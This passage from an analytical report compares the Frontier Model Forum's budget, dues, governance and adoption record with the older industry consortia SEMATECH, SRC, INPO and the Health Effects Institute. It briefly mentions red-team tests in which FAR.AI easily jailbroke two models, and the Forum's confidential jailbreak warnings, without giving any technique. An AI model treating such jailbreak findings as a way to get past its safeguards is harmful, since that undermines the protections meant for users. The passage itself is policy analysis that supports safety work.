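SEMATECH's range reflects different estimates of its members' sales, from the $10 billion of chip sales that its dues imply to the roughly $20 billion that six members reported in 1991, some of which came from other products. SRC's figure compares its average budget with the whole industry's sales in 2000, and could easily be half or twice as large. Even on the assumption most favourable to the Forum, SRC's intensity is 11 times higher than the Forum's, and SEMATECH's is more than 100 times higher counting only dues. If the Forum has doubled its budget since June 2025, its intensity is still less than a fifth of SRC's.

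The gap is also growing. Anthropic and OpenAI together sold about $5.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $27 billion a year later, so a flat fee fell by about four fifths relative to their sales. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported no change in OpenAI's annual sales rate since September. But that rate is well above the $24 billion to $30 billion used here, so the Forum's intensity would keep falling for a while even if neither company grew.

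A comparison with research spending gives a similar result. The four larger companies reported about $214 billion of research and development in those same accounts, including some of Amazon's infrastructure spending. The Forum's $3 million is 0.0014% of that, while SRC's average budget was about 0.4% of the chip industry's research spending in 2000. Much of the $214 billion has nothing to do with AI, but even if only a tenth went to AI, the Forum's share would be 0.014%, less than a twentieth of SRC's.

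### SEMATECH's dues rule applied to the Forum

SEMATECH charged members 1% of sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, which a company reached at $1.5 billion in sales. Anthropic and OpenAI now take in that much within weeks, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft presumably sell more than that in AI each year. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so it might owe anything from the minimum to the maximum. The same rule would therefore raise $76 million to $90 million a year, at least 25 times what the Forum collects.

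Adjusting SEMATECH's maximum contribution for inflation raises it to $42 million per company and the total to at least $213 million. A maximum is justified because without one, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would owe $590 million to $680 million, more than any safety consortium could sensibly spend in its first years.

The Forum's fee is half of what SEMATECH charged its smallest members, or less than a fifth after adjusting for inflation. It is also regressive in the way SEMATECH's critics disliked. Anthropic pays about $14 for every $1 million of its sales, while a developer with sales of $50 million would pay $10,000 per $1 million, about 700 times as much. A fee of 0.05% of AI sales, which is SRC's intensity, would cost that small developer $25,000 a year and raise about $32 million from Anthropic and OpenAI.

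The members could probably afford $15 million a year. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on operations in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by 凤凰网, and Anthropic lost $567 million. But $15 million a year is about 0.03% of OpenAI's losses at that rate, and Nolan reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic also booked about $2 billion in charges that quarter for a programme that matches its employees' donations. That is more than 160 times everything the Fund has ever had, though it isn't clear how much will go to AI safety.

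It is unclear whether the Forum could spend the money well, since it spent only half of its first $2 million. The Fund, however, turned down about 90 proposals in its last round, and another 30 projects at its average grant of $473,000 would have cost about $14 million. Some of those proposals were surely weak, but it is hard to believe that the 11 it funded were the only ones of more than 100 that deserved support.

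### Who decides, who may join and what leaving costs

In the older consortia, outsiders usually gained influence by providing something the members needed. DARPA got a non-voting seat at SEMATECH because it provided funding, and suppliers got a voting seat because chipmakers depended on their machines. NIST helped pick the research centres in the SRC programme it helped fund. However, neither funder of the Health Effects Institute sits on its board.

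The Forum has no outside funders or directors. Its company directors are employees of its members, so outsiders have no formal way to make it study something else. By contrast, four of the Fund's eight donors are not AI developers. An independent manager handled their money until 2025, when control passed to the Forum's board. Nothing public suggests that these four donors gained any formal say when that happened.

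SRC and SEMATECH left research priorities largely to members' engineers, while the Forum's board consists mostly of policy executives. The lack of engineers may matter less for writing guidance than it would have for chip research, since someone with authority over policy has to agree to the text.

On membership, the Forum looks most like SEMATECH in its early years, since all its members are American companies and it lacks the foreign rivals its industry worries about most. Those gaps were acceptable for SEMATECH, because a chipmaker outside the group harmed nobody by using worse equipment. INPO is the better standard for a safety body, and every operator belongs to it. FAR.AI's tests show why broad membership matters but isn't enough, because the two models it easily broke came from xAI, a non-member, and Google, a founder.

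The costs of leaving differ more than the rules for joining:

- **INPO.** A utility that left would lose access to the insurer that the industry owns, and it would still face the NRC.
- **SEMATECH.** Members had to give two years' notice. A company paying the maximum owed another $30 million after it decided to go, though it could still buy the improved machines a few months later than members.
- **SRC.** A company that leaves stops receiving new licences and loses its regular calls with researchers.
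- **Health Effects Institute.** A carmaker that stopped paying would save its share of about $5 million a year, and would still have to meet limits based partly on the institute's research.
- **Forum.** The Frontier Model Forum asks for at least three years of support, or $1.5 million at the current fee. After that a member can stop paying and still read all the guidance.

A company that left the Forum would lose access to confidential warnings about jailbreaks and threats, which may be the only thing the Forum offers that a company can't get for free. It would also attract bad publicity. The fee is tiny for any of the six members, so it can't explain much about who stays. The Forum is stable in the sense that nobody will quit to save money, but for the same reason, continued membership is weak evidence of the Forum's value. SEMATECH's members gave better evidence of its value when they paid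 more after the federal subsidy ended.

### How far adoption is documented

INPO and SEMATECH each have a documented case at the third grade of adoption, a changed decision. INPO's is the departures at Peach Bottom's owner, and SEMATECH's is its members' purchases of American equipment. SRC's clearest case, the roadmap, is at the second grade, written procedure.

The Health Effects Institute is hard to place on the scale because its research affects carmakers through the EPA's limits. Those limits may have affected them more than most voluntary guidance could.

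The virology test is the best case for the Forum and the Fund, and it reaches the second grade. The Forum would reach the third grade with one documented repair that came from its members' exchanges. SEMATECH's evidence at that grade includes a case as minor as an electricity bill.

Outside scrutiny accounts for part of the difference. GAO began reviewing SEMATECH within two years of its founding because Congress was paying for half of it. GAO's fullest review drew on about 55 interviews, including some at chipmakers outside the consortium. Nobody has a comparable duty to examine the Forum, which takes no public money. The Forum could easily afford an outside study of the same size that included companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

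### Is the comparison fair?

SEMATECH's full budget is the wrong benchmark for the Forum because SEMATECH ran a chip plant and the Forum writes documents. The International 300mm Initiative is a closer match, since it agreed on standards and tested machines without paying to develop them. It cost each company about $2.8 million a year in today's money, between five and six times the Forum's fee. Like the Forum, SRC and the Health Effects Institute have no laboratories of their own. SRC's budget is about 30 times the Forum's, and the Health Effects Institute's is about five times the Forum's.

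The Forum's budget also omits the time that members' experts give. If each company contributed the equivalent of five full-time specialists at $600,000 a year each, that would add $18 million and bring the Forum to $21 million. This is more than the Health Effects Institute but well below the 300mm initiative, whose members also lent engineers. Five specialists per company is probably an overestimate.

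A stronger objection is that members do their safety research themselves. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If all of that went on research, 6% would be at most $600 million a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. But much of the compute serves customers, and if half of it does, safety compute comes to about $1.2 billion a year, excluding salaries.

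That is 400 times the Forum's budget, so the Forum is plainly a small part of its members' safety work. But chipmakers also did most of their research in-house, and their industry still put the equivalent of 0.4% of its research spending through SRC. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $4.8 million of its safety budget on joint work each year, nearly ten times its Forum fee. The fee would match SRC's rate only if research took about 5% of the company's compute spending, which is hard to believe of a company that trains frontier models. SEMATECH's dues could take a larger share. The six members in Irwin and Klenow's sample together spent about $2.2 billion on research in 1991 and could owe up to $90 million in dues, or 4% of that spending.

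AI companies publish some of their in-house safety findings, so rivals benefit without a consortium, an advantage that chipmakers' research lacked. Companies can't get a common test, a shared threshold or a warning about an unannounced flaw from each other's papers, but these are cheap to produce together. This is a fair argument that the Forum needs less money than SRC did, though it is less persuasive for the Fund, which exists to pay for research.

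Is it simply too young? The Forum turned three in July 2026, so it is worth asking where the others stood at that age:

| Body | Around its third year |
|---|---|
| SRC, 1984–1985 | Had set the industry's technical goals for 1994. Most of the products it later traced to its research were about a decade away |
| SEMATECH, 1990 | Had built a plant, abandoned its first plan and adopted guidelines for working with suppliers. Had spent perhaps $1.6 billion in today's money |
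| Health Effects Institute, 1983 | Seems not to have published its first numbered research report until the mid-1980s |
| INPO, 1982 | Had been sending teams to inspect plants for about two years |
| Forum, 2026 | Had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, and set up a confidential channel after 20 months. Had taken in about $8 million |

The objection has some force on adoption. Three years after their founding, SRC and the Health Effects Institute had little to show, and SEMATECH was recovering from a bad start. The Forum's written work and information-sharing agreement look respectable by comparison. But three years is a long time in the AI industry, because safety tests reach developers much faster than chip research reaches factories. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 listed the virology questions a month after SecureBio published them, while SRC's research typically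 took 10 to 12 years to appear in a product.

Differences in the bodies' ages explain even less about the differences in their funding. SEMATECH had its full budget almost from the start, while the Forum's income seems to have grown only because two more companies joined.

Even without the federal match, dues came to $100 million a year, an average of about $7 million per member, or $20 million in today's money, compared with $500,000 at the Forum. Vehicle and engine makers pay half of the Health Effects Institute's core budget, and their share, about $7 million a year in today's money, is more than double the combined dues of the Forum's far richer members.

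### What follows from the product and what members chose

The Forum may differ from the chip consortia because safety is a different kind of product. That could explain the differences it shares with the Health Effects Institute or INPO, the two older safety bodies, but it can't fully explain the ones it shares with neither.

The Forum's guidance is open because it concerns safety, and a safety body can't reasonably give its members the several-month head start that SEMATECH offered. The Forum therefore has little to give members in exchange for their dues.

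This makes low spending by the companies unsurprising, but SEMATECH, SRC and the Health Effects Institute all received government money on top of their members' dues. The Forum's budget includes no outside money. If outside funders matched its dues at the ratio in SRC's long-range programme, they would add $7 million to $17 million a year. Taxpayers' money is harder to justify when the members are this rich, and governments can change their minds, as the Commerce Department did with SRC's institute.

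The nature of the product also requires secrecy about dangerous results, such as working jailbreaks, so some adoption must happen out of public view. INPO also kept its grades from the public, but it showed them to all its members' chief executives. Similarly, each Forum member could report which of the Forum's recommendations it follows, and the six chief executives could compare the answers. To avoid antitrust trouble, the answers would have to leave out release dates and commercial plans.

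The Forum's members can't create a regulator like the one behind INPO, but they could publish comparable figures about themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported how it divides its compute, among other things, and argued that the public needs more information. If the other five members used the same method to publish the share of their compute that goes to safety each year, outsiders could compare the companies.

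The Forum's all-company board, missing Advisory Board and flat fee are choices that don't depend on what it produces. The Health Effects Institute also works on safety but keeps sponsors off its board, and SEMATECH tied dues to sales. The Forum's members could change any of these arrangements at a board meeting. They could also refill the Fund with another round the size of the last one, which would cost $5.2 million, or about $870,000 for each of the six companies.
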